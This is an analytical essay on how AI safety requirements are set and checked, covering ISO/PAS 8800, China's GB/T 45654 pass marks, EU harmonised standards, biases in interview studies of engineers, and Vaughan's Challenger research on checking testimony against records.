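In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which contains 49 requirements. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO produces faster than a full standard and may later turn into one. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, summarise five of the main clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, each of which leaves a decision to the team applying it.

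| Clause | What the team has to do | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 7, safety management | Plan the safety work from first requirements to retirement | Who does what, and when |
| 8, assurance argument | Arrange the evidence into a case that the system is safe | How much evidence is enough |
| 9, requirements | Turn a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable criteria | The value of each criterion |
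| 11, data | Collect, label, check and maintain the data, and look for hazards in the dataset itself | How much variety is enough |
| 12, testing | Check the system against its requirements and in real conditions | Which conditions to test |

The assurance argument in clause 8 is a safety case for the AI system. The team has to re-examine it at set points and return to the requirements if the argument no longer holds.

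ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, places the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800 and keeps a component that prepares the data without AI under ISO 26262, even if both are part of the same AI system.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends several starting points for AI safety requirements, including the range of inputs the system may receive, the safety requirements passed down from the rest of the vehicle, and weaknesses found in use. This is good advice for finding requirements a team has missed, but it doesn't produce a threshold.

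Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used the two older standards to work out error rates for the AI component. But neither of those standards gives a clear method for doing this, so an engineer can follow the references from one document to the next and still not have an error rate.

### China's numerical pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, sets numerical pass marks. The final version, GB/T 45654—2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix, marked as for reference, describes how to test this and sets further pass marks.

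| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | Main text and appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | Appendix |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | Appendix |
| Acceptable training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% | Appendix |
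| Acceptable training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% | Appendix |

The second limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. A chatbot could still pass after answering 15 of 300 questions it should have refused.

The 90% mark is weaker than it looks because it applies to all the risks together, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to endangering somebody's health. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 have to be about endangering health. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 20 and answered the rest acceptably would score 99%. The simulated braking system likewise met its overall limit despite often missing half-hidden pedestrians.

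The numerical requirements also depend on judgement, because somebody has to write the questions and the rules for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. Easier questions produce a better score. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to reach the 90%, helped draft the standard. The standard doesn't derive that figure from a tolerable amount of harm, though its drafters could explain why they didn't choose 99%.

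The appendix also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. That is at least twice as long as the list of sensitive terms described to Ren and colleagues, but their interviews are undated, so the shorter list may predate the standard.

### Where Europe's standards stand

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286, on quality management, had been listed by October 2026. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that is also meant to cover areas such as risk management,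 cybersecurity and logging.

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company in any sector organises its work, so it can't specify, for example, how many tumours skin-cancer software may miss.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies have more time to prepare, since the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The standards bodies have also tried to work faster. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and leave the comments for the next version. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development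 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What engineers found missing

Researchers noticed the gap between machine learning and car-safety standards years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. In 2018, Henriksson and colleagues published first results on adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning. In 2019, Borg and co-authors, including staff of the truck maker AB Volvo, warned that deep neural networks created new difficulties for safety assessment.

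Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. A requirements engineer said that ISO 26262 didn't cover how to tell whether training data is representative. The interviews took place no later than January 2023, almost two years before the publication of ISO/PAS 8800, which has a clause on data. The complaint was fair at the time, but it isn't evidence about today's standards.

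Some teams worked around the problem by putting the safety requirement on a conventional monitor, which ISO 26262 handles well, and treating the neural network as ordinary software. A functional safety manager pointed out that engineers then have to protect the monitor's memory and communications from the less critical software running beside it.

### How carmakers use the new specification

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld wrote their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 people about standards for cars that depend heavily on software, then six others to evaluate their proposals. The interviews are undated but took place between the publication of ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and June 2026. The first 12 had a median of 25 years' experience, but only four worked in system or functional safety. The rest were researchers,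 business developers and an IT architect.

Some participants knew the specification, but the thesis found no company formally applying it. One participant had heard colleagues say they were "thinking about ISO 8800". This isn't surprising for a voluntary document that was at most 18 months old. It will also probably change, so a company that reorganises its work now may have to do so again for the next version. An industry researcher called the situation "a chicken and egg thing", because the industry relies on standards that its own engineers have to write while the technology is still developing.

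The older standard, ISO 26262, caused more friction. A functional safety engineer said programmers fairly commonly wrote the code before the systems group finished the analyses. "Doing hazard analysis after the fact is reprehensible," the engineer said. Another safety engineer described teams that left requirements and documentation until the end and then saw the standard as an obstacle. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis as the first step of a safety assessment and design as the fifth. A late analysis can still find a hazard, but by then the team has already built the product and has a reason to defend it.

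Time pressure explains some of this. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight automotive experts and found that a hazard analysis took several weeks to months, and that even a slight change to a system's operating speeds meant revising it. Companies could therefore be tempted to collect many changes and analyse them together. The thesis suggests that the conflict between fast updates and slow analysis remains, but it isn't fully independent evidence because Berger also examined it.

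The most striking remark in the thesis is about ISO 26262: "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." It came from Participant 6, an industry researcher. The thesis doesn't print what "that" referred to, so the speaker may have meant the whole standard or one tedious analysis. The same person also:

- called it "senseless" to require a list of every way software can fail, since there are usually millions;
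- said that nobody could keep a safety case up to date through thousands of software updates;
- said that cars now come in too many variants to test them all;
- distinguished complying with ISO 26262 from making cars safe.

Several of the sharpest criticisms in the thesis therefore come from one participant. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld conclude that the burden of verification leads many people to take shortcuts or even lie about compliance, but this is the only quotation they give about lying. That is good reason to check a company's claim of conformance, though it is poor evidence that most such claims are false.

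When a team changes an existing system, ISO 26262 lets it leave out or alter certain activities if it records why. This is called tailoring. Someone who sees a colleague skip an analysis therefore can't tell whether it is a shortcut or a permitted exception without checking the written reason.

### When software writes the safety documents

The six people in the second group all worked in safety or conformance. They discussed how far AI tools could help a team meet ISO/PAS 8800, and all six thought the tools could help a great deal in drafting the safety plan. One functional safety engineer said that the evidence for a safety case is scattered and that people currently collect it by hand. The engineer said people usually copy and paste, and considered this more error-prone than giving an AI tool the context.

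A system safety engineer was more worried, because an AI tool could produce a complete hazard analysis that read well throughout but whose content "might be bogus". If that happens often, a well-written document will become weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the hazards. An assessor could then ask the engineers to explain a few entries in person. The participants also wanted people to stay involved in the work, mainly because somebody has to be accountable for it.

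### What regulators and companies both wanted

Most of these studies include only people who have to meet the standards. But Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023, cited by Saeeda and Abraham) interviewed experts from both regulators and industry about automated vehicles that use machine learning to change how they drive after release. The interviews took place in or before 2022.

The experts strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the vehicles are in use. They also strongly supported letting a system change itself within limits approved in advance, but disagreed about whether a person should have to oversee each change. They doubted that regulators could maintain the necessary knowledge and staff, or that anyone could define the limits clearly enough.

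Agreement between regulators and companies is more persuasive than a preference held by only one side. But these experts were discussing what the rules should be, so the study can't show whether companies follow existing rules. ISO/PAS 8800 has since made an assurance argument a requirement, which fits the experts' preference for safety cases.

### Comparing a standard, a certificate and an interview

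A standard sets out what a team ought to do, a certificate records what an assessor accepted, and an interview gives one person's account of what happened. They can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose a carmaker's braking system is certified to ISO 26262, which requires the team to do the hazard analysis before writing the code. The assessor saw a complete analysis and accepted it, but an engineer tells an interviewer that the team did the analysis after writing the code.

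| Question | Standard | Certificate | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the team have to do? | Settles it | Doesn't settle it | Shows how engineers understand it |
| Did an assessor accept the evidence? | Doesn't settle it | Settles it | May show how strict the assessor was |
| Did the hazard analysis come before the code? | Shows only that it should have | Settles it only if the assessor checked the dates | Gives one person's account |
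| Why is the maximum miss rate 7%? | Rarely gives a reason | Helps if the assessor recorded the reason | Often the best source |
| How often does the system miss a pedestrian? | Doesn't settle it | Depends on the tests behind it | Doesn't settle it |

How much a certificate is worth depends on the assessor. Participant 6 said that auditors were usually reasonable about the many updates, and that companies generally showed them evidence of "doing some job". A sensible auditor may well accept less paperwork for a trivial update, but if auditors do this often, two companies with the same certificate may have done very different amounts of work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld didn't examine any audit files, so they couldn't check how often this happened.

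### The case for standards

ISO 26262 gives a carmaker and its supplier the same terms and the same minimum list of documents to start from. Engineers who complain about a standard rarely describe what would happen without it, but the product teams that built on language models had no comparable standard, and some of them couldn't agree on what a bad score would mean. ISO 26262 has also gained some legal force. Nouri and colleagues note that before a company can release an automated lane-keeping system in Europe, an auditor competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 has to assess it.

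If a car hits a pedestrian, the paperwork also lets investigators trace the failure back through the test and the requirement to the person who approved it. They would find this much harder at a company that never documented its requirements, as was the case at some of the fairness practitioners' companies. Even the engineer who condemned late hazard analysis considered documentation important, while warning that it can become excessive.

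Standards also pass on experience that no single team has. A young company can learn from ISO 26262, rather than from an accident, to look for hazards before it designs the system. ISO revises its documents as critics find mistakes, and the industry researcher who described a chicken-and-egg problem expected ISO/PAS 8800 to improve similarly. But the process is slow. Six years passed between the first results from Henriksson and colleagues and the publication of ISO/PAS 8800, and in that time carmakers had to decide for themselves how to apply ISO 26262 to neural networks.

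## Biases of interview evidence

An engineer's remark may be the only evidence that a team did its hazard analysis after writing the code. How much to trust the remark depends on how the researchers recruited the engineer, what they asked, and what they did with the answer.

### Who gets interviewed

Researchers often find participants through people they already know. For their 2021–22 interviews, Habibullah and colleagues sent open calls to the Swedish car industry and to their own contacts, then asked interviewees to suggest others. Three of the nine authors worked in the industry, two at Zenseact, which develops driving software, and one at the annotation company Kognic. These connections probably helped, because few engineers will discuss unreleased systems with a stranger. But people may recommend colleagues who think as they do, and an engineer who finds requirements easy has little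 reason to spend two hours discussing them.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* chose Sweden partly for convenience, but it calls the country's car industry representative of the industry worldwide because some Swedish carmakers belong to groups such as Geely and Volkswagen. This argument is weak because a Chinese owner doesn't ensure that engineers in Gothenburg work like those in Hangzhou. The sample also covered only three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company.

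Readers can also easily count these interviews more than once, because the researchers published three papers about them: a conference paper on requirements, a longer paper that adds quality and development methods, and *Automotive Perception Software Development*, which covers data, annotation and suppliers. All three papers report on the same 19 participants, so adding up their samples gives a mistaken total of 57.

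Saeeda and Abraham conducted separate interviews in 2025, so their study adds evidence. But they work at the same two Gothenburg universities, Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, and they drew on some of the same organisations. Their 16 participants included two people from Zenseact, one from Kognic and a researcher from the University of Gothenburg. They say the 13 practitioners came from 13 companies, but their table names only 11. When the two sets of interviews agree, this may reflect an industry-wide problem or the habits of a few connected firms.

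Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited red teamers from public records. They searched for published collections of prompts, ranked the creators by downloads, citations and similar measures, and sent invitations from the top of the list. This method misses any company that keeps all its red-teaming prompts secret. Invitees from industry also accepted less often (three of 16, or 19%) than the other invitees (19 of 60, or 32%).

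### What participants can't disclose

The engineers in the 2021–22 interviews weren't allowed to disclose the most important fact, their target levels, and the researchers couldn't publish the transcripts or details of how the companies worked. Readers therefore learn that engineers find it hard to choose a target, but not which targets they chose or whether one company's is a hundred times stricter than another's.

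When companies keep their actual targets secret, examples tend to take their place. One engineer used the figure of one collision in a billion hours to explain how a target works, and a careless reader could easily repeat it as the industry's actual target. Companies may also be selective about what they keep secret, since they have less reason to hide a strict limit than a lax one.

### Why honest people give misleading answers

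Participants may want to look competent, but they can also mislead without lying. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, describe factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them concluded that they had instead reported how often they pictured themselves going or thought they should go. An engineer who is asked how the team checks annotations may likewise describe the official procedure instead of what the team does.

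The way interviewees present themselves can also make a company look worse. Ethics staff who lost an argument may exaggerate the resistance they met, just as product managers may play down their own power.

Interviewees also misremember their work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues prepared for each interview by reading the participant's papers and dataset descriptions, and based their questions on them "to reduce idealized recall". This is sensible, but it helps less with recalling which harms a dataset's creator considered and left out, because a published dataset contains only the prompts its creator kept.

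Participants may also fear that readers will recognise them. Saeeda and Abraham say they removed sensitive identifiers, but their table lists each participant's role, employer and years of experience under the ID used to label the quotations. One participant is the chief executive of a named company. Even if the participants agreed to this, they would have had a reason not to embarrass their employers. The paper is about requirements that fall out of date, yet none of its 23 quotations describes an outdated requirement at the speaker's own company. The researchers report that participants did describe missing documents and postponed checks, so participants may have made franker remarks that the paper doesn't quote.

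Group interviews make it even harder for engineers to speak candidly. In the 2021–22 interviews by Habibullah and colleagues, 17 of the 19 participants spoke in front of at least one other participant, and one session paired an engineer with a manager. The researchers described opinions within the groups as "rather harmonized" and reasoned that people who disagreed would have objected. Colleagues do correct each other's mistakes, but an engineer may not want to contradict a manager in front of researchers.

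### Questions that shape the answers

Before asking the 19 participants about requirements, the interviewers showed them a diagram linking data quality to the quality of the car's functions. They then asked how requirements passed from one end of the diagram to the other. Seventeen participants discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones, but they might not have raised the subject without this prompting.

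Low counts are just as hard to interpret. Only three of the 19 discussed methods for ensuring data quality, but the other 16 may have used such methods every day without mentioning them. Two of the nine parts of the interview guide, both on trade-offs between qualities, were covered only if time allowed, so a group that didn't mention trade-offs may have run out of time. Similarly, the Brazilian interviews can't show that the team ignored discrimination, because nobody asked about it.

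Saeeda and Abraham asked participants about evolving requirements, including the causes and consequences of the changes, and then treated their emphasis on change as a finding that emerged from the interviews. But people who are asked about changing requirements will naturally talk about change. Although the study can describe how requirements become outdated, it can't show that this is a bigger problem than requirements that were wrong from the start.

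### How researchers turn answers into findings

Coders, the people who label the transcripts, may find what they expect. Saeeda and Abraham illustrate verification debt with a participant's remark, "You move from binaries into quantum in the future." Verification debt is the build-up of checks that a team has to repeat because the old results no longer apply. The quote doesn't mention verification or any existing car. The rest of the transcript may support the label, but a researcher looking for verification debt could find it in almost any remark about new technology.

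The choice of quotations can also affect what readers conclude. Three of Saeeda and Abraham's 16 participants were academics, but they supplied nine of the 23 quotations, while five of the 13 practitioners aren't quoted at all. An academic's view of what a car needs is weaker evidence of how companies work than an engineer's account of a project. Similarly, one industry researcher made several of the sharpest remarks about ISO 26262, and one applied scientist gave several of the most striking details about ethics reviews.

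Two quotations can also come from the same conversation. *Automotive Perception Software Development* supports the claim that inconsistent annotation is worse than imprecise annotation by quoting two people, whose labels suggest that they took part in the same group interview. The researchers also asked people at a workshop to vote on the most important annotation problems. Consistency came first with five of 31 votes, only one more than each of three other topics. The comparison with precision is more convincing, because the two topics about precision received only one vote in total.

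The two papers differ on who attended the workshop meant to check the findings. Habibullah and colleagues report roughly 20 people, many of them interviewees, while the other paper reports 25, including five interviewees. If the second count is right, 14 of the 19 interviewees were absent and couldn't correct misunderstandings there.

Some teams report how well two coders agreed. Saeeda and Abraham give a Cohen's kappa of 0.8, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two coders each applied a label to 80 of 800 passages, a kappa of 0.8 would mean that only about 66 passages got the label from both. They could agree on a smaller share for a rarer label, and a single kappa for the whole study would not show this.

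Researchers dispute whether interview studies should report statistics on agreement between coders. Supporters argue that if two people can't apply a label consistently, readers have no reason to trust it. Critics reply that interpretation isn't measurement, and that two coders who share an assumption can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give no agreement statistic. Their two coders compared lists of labels after the first few interviews, merged them and settled later disagreements by discussion. This process can produce a better reading than either coder's alone, but readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed or whose view was adopted.

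A high kappa is useful evidence that the labels are clear, but it doesn't show that they are the right labels. Letting readers see the interview passages that were labeled matters more.

Classifying interviews with a language model adds another source of error. In the 2025 interviews with AI researchers, Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants into categories. Suppose that ten of 25 people clearly agree with a prediction and 15 hedge. A model that classifies one in three hedged answers as agreement would count 15 supporters instead of ten. A person could make the same mistake, but a model may repeat it in every transcript, and running it again may reproduce the error. A model can still help find passages that a tired reader has missed, if a person checks the count against the transcripts.

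### What ten interviews can show

Small samples would be a problem even without these biases. In the study of ten people that Heyn and colleagues published in 2023, five said that safety standards gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. Suppose the researchers had picked the ten at random from all such engineers. The 95% interval contains every true share *p* that is reasonably compatible with five out of ten. One common method, the Wilson interval, finds its ends by solving this equation:

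|0.5 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

The share of engineers who have this complaint could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen engineers had complained, the interval would run from 40% to 60%. None of the interview studies used random samples, so even the wide interval overstates their precision.

A small sample can also miss a view. If a proportion *p* of people hold it, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen participants holds it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a view held by 10% of people, that probability is about 35% with ten interviews and 59% with five, the number that Li and colleagues conducted with benchmark developers. Researchers would need 29 random interviews for a 95% chance of hearing the view at least once.

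The formula is valid only if people answer independently, but colleagues often share a view because they share an employer. Suppose that everyone at one company in ten considers a certain test useless, and nobody elsewhere does. If 19 engineers came from 19 randomly chosen companies, there would be about a 14% chance that none of them mentioned this view. If they came from only five companies, as in the 2021–22 interviews, the chance would be 59%, because the interviews would provide only five independent answers on this question.

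Even ten interviews can establish that something happens. One truthful account of a team that did its hazard analysis late is enough to show that this occurs. A careful interviewer can also learn why it happened, which a survey of a thousand engineers might miss if its designers didn't know to ask.

### When researchers claim saturation

Habibullah and colleagues argued that their sample was large enough because new labels became much rarer after the fifth group interview. This is some evidence that they had heard the common themes, but only two group interviews remained, and a topic that comes up in one interview in ten has an 81% chance (0.9²) of not coming up in either.

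The last sessions may also have been smaller. Sessions F and G had three participants between them, including the only one described as a system safety engineer. If the letters follow the order of the interviews, new labels became less frequent just as the researchers began speaking to fewer people at a time. The researchers had also written some of the labels in advance from their own questions, which left fewer themes to discover.

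Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped recruiting red teamers when they judged they had reached saturation. All 22 participants had a background in computer science. Another computer scientist might have added little, but a psychiatrist or a former police officer might have named a harm that none of the 22 had considered. A claim of saturation is therefore more convincing when the researchers looked for people likely to disagree.

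### The dispute over talk and conduct

Jerolmack and Khan argue that even if researchers fixed all these problems by interviewing a large random sample and labelling the answers perfectly, they still couldn't assume that people do what they say. Jerolmack and Khan call this the attitudinal fallacy, "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". In their view, both talk and conduct depend on the situation, and an interview is an unusual situation.

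In a study from the 1930s, businesses treated Chinese guests better than their later answers suggested. Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, and hotels, restaurants and campgrounds refused to serve them only once in 251 visits. When he later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes.

A more recent study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found the opposite. They asked employers about a hypothetical job applicant, and the answers implied that 61.7% would call back a black man with a criminal record. When such men applied for real jobs, employers called back 14.7%. Because the error can go in either direction, treating every answer more pessimistically would not correct it.

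Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help to reconstruct past events and describe practices that researchers can't observe. They note that what people say about voting predicts quite well how they vote. But they want researchers to show that talk predicts conduct in the case they are studying, or limit their conclusions to what people say. They generally prefer ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time watching people in their ordinary surroundings.

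Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that the match between attitudes and behaviour is too narrow a test, and that researchers should ask what each method is best suited for. In their own work, interviews revealed how institutions, social categories and status differences shape people's experience. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, summarises a related reply that talk matters in itself because it is a kind of action.

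This reply is especially strong for safety requirements, because people often set them by talking. If a lawyer tells a meeting that a change is legally required, the product may change as a result. But an interviewer hears only a later account of the meeting, which may leave out the argument that nearly won.

The objection can also apply to the reasons people give. Jerolmack and Khan retell a case from Alice Goffman's fieldwork among young men in Philadelphia who were wanted by the police. One man said he had missed a parents' day at his son's school because he might be arrested. He also owed the school money, and after paying, he proudly went to a parent–teacher conference. Critics have since questioned parts of Goffman's fieldwork, but the case illustrates how a reason can be true and still serve as an excuse. Similarly, the engineer who said his team treated a model as a black box because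 the supplier wouldn't share the details may have been right, but it would still help to know whether the team had ever asked for them.

Lamont and Swidler are right that interviews have uses beyond predicting behaviour, but readers who want to know whether a system is safe usually care about behaviour. Jerolmack and Khan's objection therefore matters a great deal for some findings about safety requirements and very little for others.

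| Finding | How exposed is it to the objection? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 downstream developers tested for failures | Very | It is a claim about conduct, and developers know they are supposed to test |
| Responsible-AI staff thought that STPA would give their work structure | Very | They were judging a method they had only just learned about |
| Product teams would choose a superficial fix "9 times out of 10" without ethics staff | Very | One person was estimating what colleagues would do |
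| Product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" | Partly | It is good evidence of how they saw their role, but not of how much power they had |
| The Brazilian team never settled how often its classifier had to be right | A little | A participant admitted it, and researchers could compare the account with project documents |
| A practitioner thought that 80% accuracy made a model fair | Hardly | The interviewer heard the misunderstanding directly |
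| An engineer asked what "varying weather conditions" meant | Hardly | The question itself shows that the instruction was unclear to him |

Admissions are generally more credible than boasts. Product staff who described their own tests as "vibe checks" had little to gain from saying so. This reasoning is weaker when someone criticises an employer. The engineer who said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety may have been frank, but she may instead have had a grievance.

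Ethnography could settle some of these questions, but companies rarely allow it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues considered observing red teamers at work and concluded that confidentiality made access too difficult. They also pointed out that observation alone can miss people's reasons. For example, a researcher who watches someone delete 100 prompts would still need to interview that person to learn why.

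### How AI safety researchers regard such evidence

Researchers in AI safety and ethics disagree about the value of studying people. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a 2026 conference. They asked about all research with human participants, including experiments with users, so the results apply only indirectly to interviews with engineers.

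In every discipline compared, participants valued research using human methods more than they practised it. Technical researchers had the most reservations about these methods, though the difference was modest. For serious, current risks, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, who still rated human methods more useful. For less serious, future risks, the same estimates imply that technical researchers slightly preferred the alternatives.

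One technical researcher worried that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A researcher from the social side complained about colleagues who dismiss a study for having only ten participants, and said that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" with careful questions. Ten people can explain how their team arrived at a threshold, but a researcher can also support almost any conclusion by picking their most striking quotations.

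The shortage of interview studies may be due as much to a lack of time and money as to researchers' objections to the method. Participants rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle. One lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteered for their interviews probably already favoured research with human participants. They argue that a sample with more sceptics would show an even larger divide, which is plausible but untested. All the authors have done such research themselves, and one, Shalaleh Rismani, led the 2022 interviews with responsible-AI staff.

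They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a study look valid. A developer could do this by interviewing ten of its own engineers and presenting their confidence as evidence that a model is safe.

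## How to check an interview finding against other evidence

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a chatbot company tells an interviewer, "A failed safety test never blocks a release here." A researcher could check this claim in five steps.

1. Turn the remark into a claim about particular people at a particular time. "Releases here" might mean the whole company's or only those of the engineer's team, and "blocked" might mean cancelled or just postponed. A version that records could contradict is "In 2025, the chatbot team's managers did not postpone or cancel any release because it had failed a safety test."
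2. Ask whether the speaker was in a position to know. Someone who runs the tests sees the failures, but may not attend the meeting where managers decide what to do about them. Someone who joined in October knows about March only from colleagues.
3. List the records that would exist if the claim were true, and those that would exist if it were false. If it's true, there should be reports of failed tests followed by releases on the planned dates, probably with waivers, which are signed permissions to go ahead despite a failure. If it's false, the release calendar should contain a changed date, and the minutes may give the reason.
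4. Look for the records, beginning with those that could prove the claim wrong. It helps to write the list before opening any files, because afterwards almost any document can seem to fit.
5. Interpret the result. Agreement is worth more if the records and the remark come from different people. Disagreement may mean that the speaker is wrong, that the record is wrong, or that a word such as "blocked" has two meanings. Silence is evidence only if someone would normally have written the event down and kept the record.

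Missing records are especially hard to interpret in software companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, points out that programmers' tools keep a history of code changes automatically, while companies record decisions about requirements in improvised documents, if at all. A missing log entry is therefore much stronger evidence that a code change didn't happen than a gap in the minutes is that a decision went unexplained.

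### What a log of 40 releases would prove

Suppose the company supplies a log of the team's 40 releases in 2025. Six had failed a safety test, and five of those have a waiver.

Only the six failures bear on the claim, because managers had no failed test to act on in the other 34 cases. The waivers show that managers allowed five releases to go ahead despite a failure, but not that those releases were on time, so the researcher still has to compare the planned and actual dates. The date on each waiver also matters, because if a manager signed it a week after the release, the team probably released first and asked permission later.

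The release without a waiver could decide the matter.

| What happened to the sixth release | Does the claim survive? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers delayed it, fixed the fault and passed a second test | No | Release calendar, change log, second test report |
| The team released it on time, unchanged and without permission | Yes, and the team may have broken a company rule | Test report, release date, waiver policy |
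| A manager signed a waiver that somebody then lost | Yes, if the release was on time | Emails, minutes, the manager's own files |

The log lists only releases, so it would omit a version that managers cancelled because of a failed test, just as a list of OpenAI's released models would omit GPT-6.1 Astra. The researcher also needs the list of planned releases.

If that list showed no cancellations, and managers had waived all six failures without delay, the claim would be true for 2025. But six waivers wouldn't show what managers would do about a seventh failure. Even if managers blocked 39% of failed releases, and each decision were independent, they would let six in a row through about 5% of the time.

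Failures can also disappear before anybody logs them. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The risk department changed the assumptions in its model in response, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. The researcher should therefore ask whether the chatbot team changed its tests or thresholds during the year, and how often it repeated a test until the model passed.

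Nor does the log prove that the five waivers were reckless. That depends on what the company requires before a manager can sign one.

### The Challenger study

The sociologist Diane Vaughan faced this question when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and her study is a good model for checking testimony against records. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff.

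A presidential commission reported that NASA managers had broken internal rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the case because it looked like a typical example of misconduct by an organisation. She had access to far more evidence than most researchers ever get:

- more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives;
- about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, most of them with people who never testified in public;
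- transcripts and video recordings of the public hearings;
- the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, which she obtained through freedom-of-information law.

She left many of her own interviews until later. She told Davies (*Risk in the rules*, 1996) that after such a public event people's accounts would be "distorted by retrospection", so she first worked out what had happened from documents written at the time. In 1988 she telephoned 18 people responsible for safety regulation. She didn't interview the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask questions that the commission hadn't. Those first interviews lasted four to eight hours each. The managers were recalling meetings from six years earlier, but she could compare their accounts with documents they had signed.

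Her hypothesis of misconduct could be right only if NASA had broken its own rules. She picked the three most controversial alleged violations and compared them with NASA's written procedures. In the 13th month of the project, she found that all three actions had followed the rules.

The commission misread NASA's waivers. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. Commission members thought he had ignored an order not to fly. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that allowed an exception after that review. Anyone reading the chatbot company's log would have to find out whether its waivers recorded ignored orders or exceptions allowed after review.

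Vaughan also found that summaries could mislead. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. In the original memo, Ray had written that "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed ways to improve it. He later joined the team that made those improvements.

### What "normalization of deviance" means

After the theory of broken rules failed, Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She found the same sequence repeatedly. Engineers discovered O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded, together with managers, that the risk was acceptable. The next shuttle returned safely, and that success became a precedent for accepting damage again, and eventually more of it. Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had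 produced these earlier assessments.

She called this the normalization of deviance. People inside an organisation gradually come to accept what outsiders would see as a clear departure from safe practice. They don't think they are taking a wild risk or breaking a rule, because each decision looks much like the previous one.

Precedent was only part of her explanation. Budget cuts and a crowded launch schedule had made compromises between cost and safety seem ordinary to engineers as well as managers. Information also got lost on its way up. At the lowest level of NASA's review before each flight, people argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. A researcher who had only the top-level papers would have seen hardly any sign of doubt.

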